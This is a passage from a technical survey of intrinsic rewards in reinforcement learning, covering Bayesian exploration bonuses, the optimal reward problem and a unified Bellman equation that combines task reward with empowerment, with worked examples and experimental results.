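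The typology can account for rewards that seem to contradict each other, because the appropriate reward depends on the environments the agent is likely to face. A prediction-error reward encourages the agent to seek surprise, while a surprise penalty does almost the opposite. Surprise may be worth seeking in a safe maze, but a driverless car should keep away from erratic traffic.

However, the typology mostly explains after the fact why a bonus worked or failed. To predict whether a bonus will work in a new task, a designer must roughly estimate the value of information in that task, which is the calculation the bonus was meant to spare the agent. The paper's theorems about bonuses that leave the best behaviour unchanged hold even if this estimate is inaccurate.

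### Count bonuses as approximate planning

Some exploration bonuses can be derived from the Bayesian calculation. In *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) derived them from an approximation used in dual control, the study of how to control a system while learning about it. They combined a statistical model of the agent's uncertainty with a way of turning that uncertainty into exploration, and tested the combination in mazes with movable barriers.

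Kolter and Ng later proved how close such an approximation can come. At each step their agent solves

Ṽ(s, b) = max_a [ R(s, a) + β/(1 + n(s, a)) + Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a, b) Ṽ(s′, b) ]

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action *a* in state *s*, plus any counts from the prior. The constant β sets the size of the bonus. The belief *b* is the same on both sides of the equation, so the agent plans as if it will learn nothing more, and the bonus compensates for this. Planning with a fixed belief is an ordinary decision problem that standard methods solve quickly. The agent then acts, updates its belief and plans again.

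The bonus has this form because another observation changes the predicted probabilities by at most 2/(1 + n) in total. Once the agent has tried an action many times, one more try barely changes its beliefs, so it can hardly improve the plan. Kolter and Ng prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent plans H steps ahead, β = 2H² is large enough for the bonus to cover everything the agent could gain by learning. With S states and A actions, their agent is within ε of the Bayes-optimal value on all but roughly SAH⁶/ε² steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

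The familiar bonus 1/√n fades much more slowly, and after 100 visits it is still about ten times as large as 1/(1 + n). It is used in algorithms with a different guarantee, that they will act almost as well as the best policy for the actual environment on all but a limited number of steps. Kolter and Ng proved that a bonus cannot guarantee this if it fades faster than 1/√n, meaning that it is at most β/n^p for some p > 1/2. A designer who uses 1/√n is therefore asking for more exploration than a Bayes-optimal agent would do.

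Kolter and Ng compared the two bonuses on a chain of five states, where each action had a 20% chance of doing the opposite of what the agent intended. They tried many values of β, the size of the bonus, and 2.5 was best for both. At that size the faster-fading bonus performed better. The theory's rate of decay was therefore useful in this example, but the theory also requires β = 72 for this problem, almost 30 times the best value in practice. They warn that the problem is too small for a rigorous comparison.

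Adding a bonus can also mislead an agent that has a poor estimate of the task reward. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, replace the sum with a weighted average:

r = (1 − u) r̂ + uE

where r̂ is the estimated task reward, E measures uncertainty due to lack of data, and u is E divided by its maximum. Suppose r̂ = 0.5 and the maximum of E is 1. When E = 0.9, the combined reward is 0.86, and almost all of it comes from uncertainty. When E = 0.1, the combined reward is 0.46, and almost all of it comes from the task. Ma and Lee prove that the agent's total loss comes close to the theoretical minimum over a long enough run. They measure this loss against the best policy for the actual environment, and their proofs use uncertainty that fades as 1/√n, consistent with Kolter and Ng's result. The designer still has to choose a scaling factor for E.

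### Exact planning is intractable

These approximations exist because the exact calculation is rarely feasible. With two actions and two results per action, there are 4 possible histories after one step and about a trillion after twenty. Replacing histories with counts helps, but the number of possible beliefs is still unmanageable in most environments with more than a few states. Bandits with independent arms are an exception because the Gittins index solves them exactly, but this method does not extend to environments with many states.

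One reply is that some problems are easier than others. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh, 2022) defines the difficulty of planning by how hard it is, in the worst case, to gather the information that would remove the agent's uncertainty. It then makes approximate planning tractable by simplifying the agent's possible states of knowledge.

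Another approach is to do most of the computation in advance. *VariBASed* (2026) uses neural networks to approximate the belief, the environment and the policy. Training these networks takes a lot of computation, but using them afterwards takes comparatively little. Other researchers train agents across many tasks until they explore without a bonus.

These replies support the view as an account of why an agent should explore. Intrinsic rewards can still be useful in practice, since a simple bonus may be the best approximation a designer can compute. A researcher can also use a Bayes-adaptive process without accepting the view. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same process but treats exploration as a complementary task, with an intrinsic reward calculated from the agent's belief.

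### Everything depends on the prior

In the two-arm example, the agent gave the unknown arm a 0.3 chance of being good. If that probability were 0.1, testing the arm would increase expected total reward only if the agent had at least 14 pulls. If it were 0.01, the agent would need at least 149. An agent that is too pessimistic about the arm may never pull it and so never discover its mistake.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and gives each some prior probability. For any computable policy, however bad, the paper constructs a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow it. This prior gives a high probability to an environment that behaves normally while AIXI follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. Following the policy provides no evidence against this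 environment, so its probability stays the same.

Suppose values range from 0 to 1 and the policy's expected value is above 0.1. Leike and Hutter's construction can give the threat a probability of about 0.91. Deviating is then worth at most about 0.09, so the agent keeps following the policy unless the policy's expected value becomes very low. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the result as a limitation of universal Bayesian agents.

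Leike and Hutter consider these priors unnatural, but attempts to define a natural one have failed so far. They also note that in Markov decision processes where the agent can always get back to any state, a Bayes-optimal agent does eventually act optimally if it becomes farsighted enough over time. A less extreme prior may also do little harm. Kawaguchi and Sato, in *Prior-Free Exploration Bonus for and beyond Near Bayes-Optimal Behavior*, propose a fast algorithm with near Bayes-optimal behaviour for any prior that isn't greatly misspecified. In Kolter and Ng's chain experiment, weak priors made little difference, but a strong and wrong one reduced performance. The strong prior's counts shrank the exploration bonus as if they were real experience, while giving the agent a poor model.

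Leike and Hutter suggest adding a separate exploration component to AIXI as a remedy. This partly supports the view that curiosity must be added separately, since the agent would then explore in cases where it calculates that another action has higher expected reward.

### Stopping before the best policy

Even with a reasonable prior, a Bayes-optimal agent may settle on a suboptimal policy. If γ = 0.8, the caterpillar never checks the bush, because staying on the weed is worth 105 and checking is worth about 100.5. An agent that does explore may also stop exploring too early. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5. Another action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with a prior probability of 0.5 that this step never comes. The example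 uses γ = 0.9 and scales values so that receiving 1 forever is worth 1.

At the start, trying the second action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that it will never give one rises to 102/103. Any further attempt is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries again, even if the action would have started giving rewards at step 150. *AIXIjs* (2017) presents the general theorem: if an agent considers all computable environments, no Bayes-optimal policy is guaranteed to eventually become optimal in every one of them.

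The same thing can happen with ordinary slot machines. Kolter and Ng consider one arm that pays 1 with probability 3/4 and another that always pays slightly less than 3/4. An agent whose bonus fades too fast can have bad luck with the first arm, switch to the second and never return. They prove that for some gap between the two arms' average payoffs, this happens with probability above 0.15. The agent then loses only that small gap per pull, on average. Settling on a worse policy was also not a major problem in their chain experiment.

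Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring, because guaranteeing eventual optimality would be worse. An agent with this guarantee in every computable environment can never rule out that one more attempt at something would bring maximum reward forever, so it has to keep trying everything, including actions that could destroy it. They prove that, with probability 1, such an agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself, assuming the true environment doesn't offer nearly maximum reward forever. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor and is more likely to do so when it expects to gain more information.

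The objection is more serious if only the final policy matters, as when Schäfer and colleagues evaluated agents in separate test episodes. An agent that also counts reward from training may stop exploring too early to find a good final policy. The designer can instead count only test reward, because the state can include whether the agent is in training or being tested, as Lidayan and colleagues point out. In the two-arm example, trying the unknown arm during training then loses no reward that counts, so it is worthwhile whenever the arm might be good. Maximising task reward would then produce a separate exploration phase, but the agent would have no reason to investigate anything that could not improve its test score.

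## The view that intrinsic reward is fitted to a limited agent

Kolter and Ng's bonus compensates for one weakness in an agent, planning with a fixed belief. Real agents also forget, misperceive and learn slowly. A designer who knows an agent's weaknesses can choose a reward that makes up for them. On this view, an intrinsic reward is whatever reward makes a particular agent do well in the environments it is likely to face. It is not a second goal, and it need not be an estimate of what information is worth.

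### Choosing a reward by its results

A reward function usually has two uses: the designer judges the agent by it, and the agent learns from it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the two. They call the measure of success fitness, F. For an animal, F stands for reproductive success, and for a machine it would normally be the task return. The agent itself learns from an internal reward *r*, and the best internal reward is the one that leads to the highest fitness:

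r\* = argmax_{r ∈ R} E_{M∼P} E_{h∼⟨A(r), M⟩} [ F(h) ]

Here A is the agent, including its learning algorithm and its limits. R is the set of candidate reward functions, and P gives the probability of each environment M. The history *h* is everything that happens during the agent's lifetime in M as it learns from *r*. To evaluate a candidate, the designer draws an environment from P, runs the agent in it for a whole lifetime, records the fitness, and averages over many lifetimes. The designer then chooses the candidate with the highest average.

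The agent searches for a good policy within each life, while the designer, or evolution, searches for a good reward across lives. The reward can therefore capture what all the environments have in common, such as that food is nourishing, while the agent learns what differs between them, such as where the food is.

If the set R of possible rewards includes fitness itself, the best reward can't do worse than fitness, by definition. The experiments are informative because they show when and why it does better. The internal reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum, and it may leave out the task reward or even contradict it.

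### Thirst and boxes

Singh and colleagues' first experiment used a 6 by 6 grid divided into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. The food and water were in different corners from life to life. The agent gained one point of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry, and eating stopped hunger for one step. Drinking gave no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after each drink thirst returned with probability 0.1 per step. The agent learned by Q-learning over a life of 75,000 steps. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

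The winning reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry only, 1.0 for being thirsty only and 0.5 for being neither. It significantly outperformed the best reward based on fitness alone (p < 10⁻⁵). A hungry agent therefore received 0.04 less reward if it was also thirsty, and fitness peaked at this penalty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. When the penalty was too large, the agent drank so much that it ate too little.

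Even the best fitness-based reward encouraged exploration by giving a small negative number for being hungry, where a direct translation of fitness would give zero. The agent's value estimates start close to zero. If it receives −0.05 per step and γ = 0.99, the value of staying hungry forever is −5, so any action it has not yet tried looks better than the ones it has. This makes the agent try everything, even though subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change which policy is best here.

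The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box always contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it on the step right after opening the box. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 per step. In one version, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, list the best of 54,000 reward functions for each version:

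| Situation | Food throughout | Food in second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box just opened, other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box just opened, other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

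Both winning functions make opening a box attractive, though opening one adds nothing to fitness. In the second version, the agent spent the first half of its life running between empty boxes to open them. When food appeared, it could eat at close to its full rate immediately, while an agent rewarded only for eating still had to learn that boxes contain food. It also ate from both boxes, because walking between them took less time than waiting for one to close, whereas the agent rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box.

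This is a clear case of play that is useful later, but the researchers made it easy to find by letting the reward depend on whether the boxes were open and choosing the closing probability so that visiting both boxes would be the better strategy. The comparison also leaves out the computation needed to simulate many lives for each of the 54,000 candidates.

### Why an unlimited agent gains nothing

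Singh, Lewis and colleagues also tested a more familiar kind of curiosity. A simulated bird searched a 3 by 3 grid of three dead-end corridors for a worm. Whenever it ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird could see the worm only when standing on it, and it planned as if its current observation told it everything relevant, so it could not keep track of which corridors it had already checked. Its internal reward was

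r = β_F · (just ate) + β_c · (1 − 1/c)

where *c* is the number of steps since it last took that action in that place. The second term is 0 for repeating the action taken one step ago and 0.9 for an action last taken ten steps ago. Unlike a count bonus, it recovers with time, so the bird never stops exploring.

The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for doing something the bird hadn't done lately. With these weights, the bird ate an average of 408.7 worms in 10,000 steps. With fitness as its only reward, it ate 1.09, because it kept expecting food where it had found food before. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. Random movement is the better baseline for judging systematic exploration, because the fitness-rewarded bird was mostly stuck. Against that baseline, the bird with the best weights ate almost seven times as many worms.

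*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) uses the same task to show how much of this gain depends on poor memory. Over a longer run, the forgetful bird with the best internal reward ate 0.0745 worms per step. An agent that remembered which corridors it had checked, and planned accordingly, ate 0.1153 per step with the ordinary task reward. With the internal reward, the forgetful bird therefore ate about 65% as much as the agent with a good memory.

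They then let the bird see the worm at all times but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. The worm could be up to eight steps away. A bird that planned zero steps ahead moved at random whatever its reward, so no reward could help it. At eight steps or more, no internal reward improved on the task reward alone. At depths in between, the internal reward helped considerably, and at some depths it helped at least as much as planning two steps further.

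Sorg (2011) argues in *The Optimal Reward Problem* that replacing the task reward can help only a limited agent. An agent with no limits, such as a Bayes-optimal agent with the right prior, already finds the behaviour with the highest expected task return when given the task reward, so no other reward can improve on it. A limited agent given the task reward ends up with worse behaviour, and another reward may steer it to something better.

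A short life can create the same gap if the agent learns slowly. Sorg placed a Q-learning agent in a grid with worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, and fish, worth 1 each. To catch a fish, the agent had to carry a worm across the grid without eating it. In a life of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but would have too little time left to benefit. The best internal reward for these lives penalised eating fish and rewarded eating worms, the reverse of the designer's preference. For lives of 26,000 steps or more, it rewarded eating fish and penalised eating worms. An agent using the task reward, even with the best constant added to it, did not benefit from fishing until its life was about 40,000 steps long.

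The right internal reward can also be the opposite of curiosity. In another of Sorg, Singh and Lewis's experiments, the bird's quickest route to food led through a dark room where it could not tell two locations apart. Its model of the room was always wrong, and with the task reward alone it kept walking in and out, scoring 0.0138 worms per step. The best internal reward had a weight of 0.267 on eating, 0.047 on novelty and −0.963 on errors in the model. With this reward, the bird took the longer route and scored 0.0895, close to the 0.0903 of the best policy that avoided the room. A reward for prediction error would have drawn the bird into the room. In a different grid, where a fan blew the bird away from its food, it scored 0.0782 with the same weights, compared with 0.0335 with the task reward and 0.0806 with weights chosen for that grid.

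### A difference of degree

The same search procedure produced a reward for drinking, which resembles an ordinary bodily need, and a reward for opening empty boxes, which resembles play. Neither activity adds to fitness directly. Singh, Lewis and colleagues take this as support for Barto's continuum between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. Animals inherit rewards for such activities because the activities predict having descendants. Even sex is only a predictor, though a better one than childhood play.

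Sorg compares this with an argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels about fear of snakes. Many people stay afraid of a snake after someone tells them it is harmless. People are not perfect at telling snakes apart, and they may die if they learn by making mistakes. An inherited fear of all snakes compensates for this weakness, even though it looks irrational.

The argument is about where rewards come from, so intrinsic and extrinsic rewards can still be distinguished by how an agent calculates them. By Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition, the bird's reward for actions it hasn't taken recently is intrinsic, because calculating it involves comparing the present with the past. The reward for an open box is not intrinsic, even though the behaviour looks like play, because it depends only on the state of the boxes. For machines, the task reward is still the standard by which the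 designer judges everything else, but it is only one of many rewards the agent could learn from.

### Learning the reward

Trying every reward function is feasible only when there are few of them. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* describes a method that needs less computation and adjusts the reward gradually while the agent acts. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) extended the gradient approach to intrinsic rewards computed by a neural network. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler reward, *w* · ρ(s, a), where ρ records events such as eating an apple or touching poison and *w* gives each event a weight. The agent learns its policy from this reward alone, while the algorithm adjusts *w* to increase the task return.

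The difficulty is that *w* affects the task return only through the policy. Suppose θ stands for the policy's parameters, and J_int and J_task for the expected intrinsic and task returns. One learning step changes the policy to

θ′ = θ + α∇_θ J_int

where α is the step size. The best small change to *w* is therefore one that makes this step point more nearly in the direction that raises J_task. Imagine a policy with two parameters, for which the task return rises fastest in the direction (1, 0). If rewarding apples pushes the policy along (0.8, 0.6) and rewarding poison pushes it along (−0.6, 0.8), the products with the task direction are 0.8 and −0.6. The algorithm raises the weight on apples and lowers the weight on poison. An added penalty on the size of the intrinsic gradient keeps the weights from growing without limit. In five test domains, including a version of the hungry-thirsty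 world, this method learned faster and scored better than the methods Wang and colleagues compared it with.

In the first half of the boxes experiment with delayed food, the task return is always zero, so it gives a method that looks only one step ahead no direction for adjusting *w*. The method could not learn to reward box-opening until food appeared, when it would be too late to practise. A search across whole lives does find that reward, because it compares lives after they end. The learned reward then carries knowledge from one life to the next. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) credits Zheng and colleagues (2020) with the idea that an agent can store what its tasks have in common in its reward function, as well as in its policy or its model.

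Gershman also points out that all these methods need a task score to keep the learned reward honest. Without one, the algorithm could simply give every action the maximum reward. His own proposal does without a task score and has the agent choose its own goals. For each possible goal *g*, the agent considers its expected prediction error, the discounted sum of the differences between the reward it gets and the reward it predicted. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving

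U_g(s) = V_g(s) − V̂_g(s)

where V_g is the return the agent would actually get by pursuing the goal and V̂_g is its current estimate. If a goal would bring 0.9 and the agent expects 0.2, the goal scores 0.7. Once the agent has mastered it and expects 0.9, it scores zero, and so does an impossible goal from which the agent correctly expects nothing. An agent that chose goals this way would keep moving on to new ones. However, it would somehow have to anticipate V_g for goals it doesn't yet know how to reach. Gershman has not turned the proposal into a practical algorithm or tested it in an experiment.

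### Paying for information of no use

Animals sometimes give up food for information they can't use. Gershman discusses a 1974 experiment in which Kendall let pigeons choose between two options. One always led to food, after a white light. The other led to food half the time, with a green light beforehand if food was coming and a red light if it was not. The pigeons preferred the second option, although it gave them half as much food and they could do nothing to change the outcome. When the coloured lights no longer predicted anything, they strongly preferred the reliable option, so it was the information that had attracted them to the other one.

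On a purely instrumental view, this information has no value. A defender of that view could say that the pigeons had a reasonable but mistaken prior. Outside the laboratory, an early sign that no food is coming lets a bird leave and look elsewhere, so giving something up for such signs may be sensible at first. But each time the red light comes on and the bird cannot leave, it gets evidence against this prior, and a bird that learned well would eventually switch to the reliable option. This explanation therefore fits a temporary preference better than a lasting one.

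If evolution fitted the pigeon's rewards to its limits, the preference can last. A pigeon may be unable to work out the use of each new signal, and an inherited liking for signals that predict food would help it in most environments. It would keep that liking in a laboratory where it gets less food as a result, just as the box-opening agent would go on opening boxes if the food never came. But nobody has measured how such a liking affected fitness in the environments where pigeons evolved, and a similar explanation could probably account for the opposite preference.

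People also sometimes avoid information. Eil and Rao found in 2011 that people tended to avoid information about their own intelligence or attractiveness after a hint that it might be disappointing. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and to avoid genetic testing. An agent that maximises expected task reward has no reason to refuse free information, since it can ignore what it learns. A fixed reward for information gain doesn't explain the refusal either, because bad news can contain as many bits as good news.

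Under Gershman's formula, an agent whose estimates are too high should expect disappointing news and avoid it, while one whose estimates are too low should expect good news and seek it. He suggests that the pigeons underestimated the food because the delay after the light made their estimate of it less precise. In support, pigeons choose the option that gives less food mainly when that delay is long. Recordings from dopamine neurons, which many neuroscientists think signal prediction errors, also fit: the neurons responded more to informative cues than to uninformative ones, and the size of the difference predicted how strongly an animal preferred the informative cues. This correlation doesn't establish that the prediction errors caused the preference. Testing the explanation for the pigeons would also require a measure, independent of their choices, of how much food they expected.

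## Reward and empowerment in one Bellman equation

The proposals so far all put the task first. Other researchers treat control over the environment as valuable in itself and combine it with the task reward in one objective. The clearest attempt is *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya, 2019), which extends Bellman's optimality equation so that the value of a state includes both the task reward and the control that the agent can expect from there.

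### A reward that depends on the policy

Their agent maximises

E [ Σ_t γ^t ( αR(s_t, a_t) + β log [ p(a_t | s_{t+1}, s_t) / π(a_t | s_t) ] ) ]

Here R is the task reward, and α and β are weights of zero or more. The inverse model, p(a | s′, s), is the probability that the agent took action a, given that it was in s and ended up in s′. The log ratio measures how much s′ reveals about the action. If four equally likely moves lead to four different squares, the square identifies the move, so the ratio is 1 divided by 1/4, and its natural logarithm is log 4 = 1.386 nats, or 2 bits.

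The reward that Gregor and colleagues used for practising has the same form. The log ratio, averaged over actions and results, is the mutual information between them under the agent's current policy, so this average can't exceed the state's empowerment. Belikov shows that when the agent has to learn the inverse model, the average reward falls short of the true mutual information by exactly the average divergence between the learned model and the correct one. A poor inverse model can therefore only make the agent underestimate its control, as long as the average is exact.

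Empowerment is usually defined over sequences of several actions. Leibfried and colleagues use single actions and add up the results over time, so a state's value also includes the control available in the states that follow it. They checked this in a 16 by 16 grid with nine possible moves. With α = 0, the values were highest in the open part of the grid and lowest near corners and dead ends, as expected for empowerment over several steps.

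In an ordinary Markov decision process, the reward for a given move is fixed. In the combined equation, it depends on how likely the agent is to take each action in that state. Suppose only two actions, *a* and *b*, lead to room X. If the agent never uses *b*, arriving in X shows that it chose *a*. If it uses both equally often, arriving in X leaves the choice uncertain, so the reward for *a* is lower, even though the action and its result are the same. The agent therefore can't calculate the rewards first and then find the best policy.

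A simpler version avoids this problem. The agent first learns to maximise empowerment alone, with α = 0 and β = 1, and the designer then adds the resulting measure of control to the task reward as a bonus for each state. The bonus no longer changes with the policy, so this is an ordinary decision process. It also encourages slightly different behaviour, because an agent with the bonus looks for states where it could do many things, while an agent with the joint objective has to vary its actions to collect the reward.

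### Solving for the policy and the inverse model

Leibfried and colleagues make the joint problem manageable by treating the inverse model as a separate quantity, *q*, that the agent also optimises:

V\*(s) = max_{π,q} Σ_a π(a|s) [ αR(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′|s, a) ( β log [ q(a|s′, s) / π(a|s) ] + γV\*(s′) ) ]

For any policy, the best *q* is the correct inverse model, so this extra freedom doesn't change the answer. It does make each half of the problem easy to solve while the other half stays fixed. The algorithm works like this:

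1. Set the value of every state to zero, and start with a policy that gives every action some probability.
2. Calculate the inverse model for this policy by Bayes' rule: q(a|s′, s) is proportional to P(s′|s, a)π(a|s).
3. Calculate the best policy for this inverse model: π(a|s) is proportional to exp( αR(s, a)/β + Σ_{s′} P(s′|s, a)[ log q(a|s′, s) + γV(s′)/β ] ).
4. Alternate between these two calculations until they settle. The new value of the state is β times the logarithm of the sum, over all actions, of the exponentials in step 3.
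5. Do this for every state, and repeat with the new values until they settle too.

Alternating between steps 2 and 3 is a version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which computes how much information a communication channel can carry. After M rounds, its error is at most proportional to 1/M.

Suppose a third action, *c*, leads to room Y, both rooms have the same value, and there is no task reward. If each action starts with probability 1/3, the inverse model assigns 1/2 each to *a* and *b* when the agent arrives in X, and 1 to *c* when it arrives in Y. The new policy's probabilities are therefore 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so the agent visits each room half the time. Now suppose *a* yields a task reward of 1, with α = β = 1. After one round from the same starting point, the probabilities are about 0.48, 0.17 and 0.35. With more rounds, they converge to 0.73, 0 and 0.27. The agent drops *b* because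 it only duplicates *a*, but keeps visiting Y because being able to choose between two rooms is a form of control.

To prove that the values converge, Leibfried and colleagues show that each update is a contraction. When two different sets of values are updated with any given policy and inverse model, the task reward and the log ratio are the same in both updates. Subtracting one result from the other cancels these terms and leaves γ times the difference in the value of the next state. Each update therefore shrinks the largest difference to at most γ times its previous size, and with γ = 0.9 it falls below 1% of its original size after 44 updates. Only one set of values can stay unchanged by an update, and the algorithm converges to it from any starting point. The policy, however, need not be unique. Without the task reward, the agent in the three-action example could split its visits to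 X between *a* and *b* in any way and have just as much control.

### Entropy as a special case

Changing the weights, or restricting *q*, turns the equation into several that researchers already used:

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0 | Ordinary value iteration |
| α = 0, β = 1 | Empowerment added up over time |
| α = 0, β = 1, γ → 0 | One-step empowerment of each state |
| *q* fixed at equal probability for every action | Entropy-regularised learning |
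| *q* is one set of action probabilities for all states, still optimised | Roughly, a penalty on how much actions depend on the state |

The entropy-regularised case matters most in practice because soft actor-critic, the standard algorithm that Whitney and colleagues used for comparison, is based on it. If *q* gives every action the same probability, log *q* is constant, and the agent maximises task reward plus β times the entropy of its policy. Many agents that researchers regard as ordinary reward maximisers therefore pursue a combined objective.

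Unlike mutual information, entropy does not depend on whether the actions have distinguishable results. In the three-action example with a task reward of 1 for *a*, an entropy-regularised agent chooses *a* with probability 0.58 and *b* and *c* with probability 0.21 each, even though *b* gives it no additional control. If each action has a distinct and certain result, the inverse model can always identify the action from its result, and the two objectives are the same.

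### A goal with no way out

A combined objective can also make an agent give up the task. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent can settle in one of two places. One is an open area with no task reward, where four moves always lead to four different squares that are just as open, so the agent has ln 4 ≈ 1.386 nats of empowerment per step. The other is the goal, a dead end with a task reward of 1 per step, where actions have no effect. Staying in the open area is worth 1.386β/(1 − 0.9) = 13.86β and staying at the goal is worth 10α, so the agent abandons the goal once β/α exceeds about 0.72.

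The agent's behaviour changes quickly around that ratio. Suppose α = 1 and the agent is at a junction where one action leads to the goal and another to the open area. By the formula in step 3, the agent goes to the goal 99.6% of the time if β = 0.5 and 3% of the time if β = 1.

An entropy bonus would not cause this failure. The agent loses no reward by acting randomly in the dead end, so it can collect as much entropy there as in the open, and the goal remains the better place for any β. Entropy bonuses instead conflict with goals that require precision. An agent that has to choose the same one of four actions at every step gives up 1.386 nats of entropy each time.

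The best policy for the combined objective falls short of the highest possible task return by at most (β/α) · log |A| / (1 − γ), because the mutual information is never negative and, with |A| actions, never exceeds log |A| per step. The dead-end example reaches this limit, since at β/α = 0.72 the agent can lose the entire return of 10. At β/α = 0.01, it can lose no more than 0.14. The limit assumes a finite set of actions and an exact solution, so it doesn't cover a robot with continuous motor commands and learned estimates.

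Dead ends with rewards in them are common in practice, because many tasks end when the agent succeeds. Leibfried and colleagues tried a second grid in which reaching the goal ended the episode. With empowerment alone, the goal had a low value, as did the walls, corners and a real dead end. An agent can't control anything after the episode is over, so empowerment doesn't distinguish finishing the task from dying.

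### Tests on simulated robots

The exact algorithm has to go through every state and action, so Leibfried and colleagues built approximate versions with neural networks for MuJoCo, a physics simulator for testing robot control. One version, the empowered actor-critic, maximised the joint objective. It needed two networks that soft actor-critic doesn't have, one for the inverse model and one to predict the next state. It needed the prediction because it evaluated new actions in remembered states, and its memory didn't contain the results of those actions. The other version added a separately learned empowerment bonus to soft actor-critic.

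Leibfried and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds. Both versions learned faster at the start in three pendulum tasks. The empowered actor-critic also made much better early progress with the four-legged Ant robot, and the bonus improved soft actor-critic on the one-legged Hopper and on a humanoid. By the end of training, the empowered actor-critic outperformed two older algorithms in every task except Hopper. It did not consistently outperform soft actor-critic, and adding the bonus to soft actor-critic did not always help. Leibfried and colleagues said this was not surprising, because a task may give high rewards in states where the agent has little control, in which case the two signals partly conflict.

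NeurIPS (2019) accepted the paper and published its reviews. One reviewer found the experiments unconvincing because empowerment seemed to add little to soft actor-critic or even made its policies worse. Another pointed out that soft actor-critic scored about 4,000 on the HalfCheetah running task, but about 8,000 in its original publication. Leibfried and colleagues attributed the gap to random seeds and said they had used the same seeds for every method. Using the same seeds makes the comparison fair, but a weak baseline is still easier to match.

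The lack of a clear gain over soft actor-critic is less surprising because both agents optimise versions of the same equation. The versions differ only where actions duplicate each other or have no effect. Most motor commands change a simulated robot's next position at least slightly, so this difference may often be small, while errors in the two extra networks always do harm. The advantage over the older algorithms may therefore come partly from the entropy that the joint objective shares with soft actor-critic.

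### Later combinations

Researchers have continued to combine empowerment with task reward. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses the causal links between states, actions and rewards, together with empowerment, to guide exploration. Two papers from October 2026 deal more directly with the conflict between control and task.

*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that simulate many sequences of actions, carry out the first action of the best sequence, and plan again. Earlier controllers of this kind measured empowerment with one set of imagined actions and chose their real actions by a separate rule. Chung and colleagues use the same distribution of actions for both, much as the joint objective uses one policy. Their controller maximises the task reward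 plus β times empowerment over a limited number of steps, so it needs no value function.

They tested it on pendulums that start out hanging down. The task reward is 1 whenever the pendulum is within 0.1 radians of upright and 0 otherwise. With this reward alone, the controller never managed to swing a pendulum up and keep it there, because almost no simulated sequence reached the upright position. With one of the four optimisation methods they tried, the share of time spent upright after the initial swing was:

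| Task | Empowerment alone | Empowerment and task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 59% | 100% |
| Pendulum on a cart | 76% | 99% |
| Double pendulum | 3% | 46% |

Two of the other methods failed on the double pendulum with either objective. The combination was never worse than empowerment alone.

These tasks suit empowerment because the upright position is also where the controller has the most influence. The weight on empowerment was also very small, at β = 0.0001. The term probably determines which plan is chosen when none of them earns any task reward, and has little influence once the upright position is within reach. In other tasks, empowerment and task reward could favour different behaviour. A simulated hopper with no task reward righted itself after a fall and then stayed in a crouch, which gave it more control than standing straight. Crouching is useful for recovering its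 balance, but a designer who wanted the hopper to travel would need a task reward large enough to outweigh the empowerment it gains by staying there.

Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) address the dead-end problem in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*. They warn that an agent with empowerment as an additional reward may stay in places where it has a lot of control. Their agent learns to predict the highest empowerment anywhere along its path, including the part it has already travelled, and receives a bonus based on that prediction. In the dead-end example, an agent that crosses the open area and then settles at the goal keeps a bonus based on 1.386 nats, the same as if it had stayed in the open. The bonus therefore encourages the agent to pass through the open area without encouraging it to remain there. Because this bonus depends on the agent's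 past as well as its present state, it doesn't fit into the unified equation as it stands.

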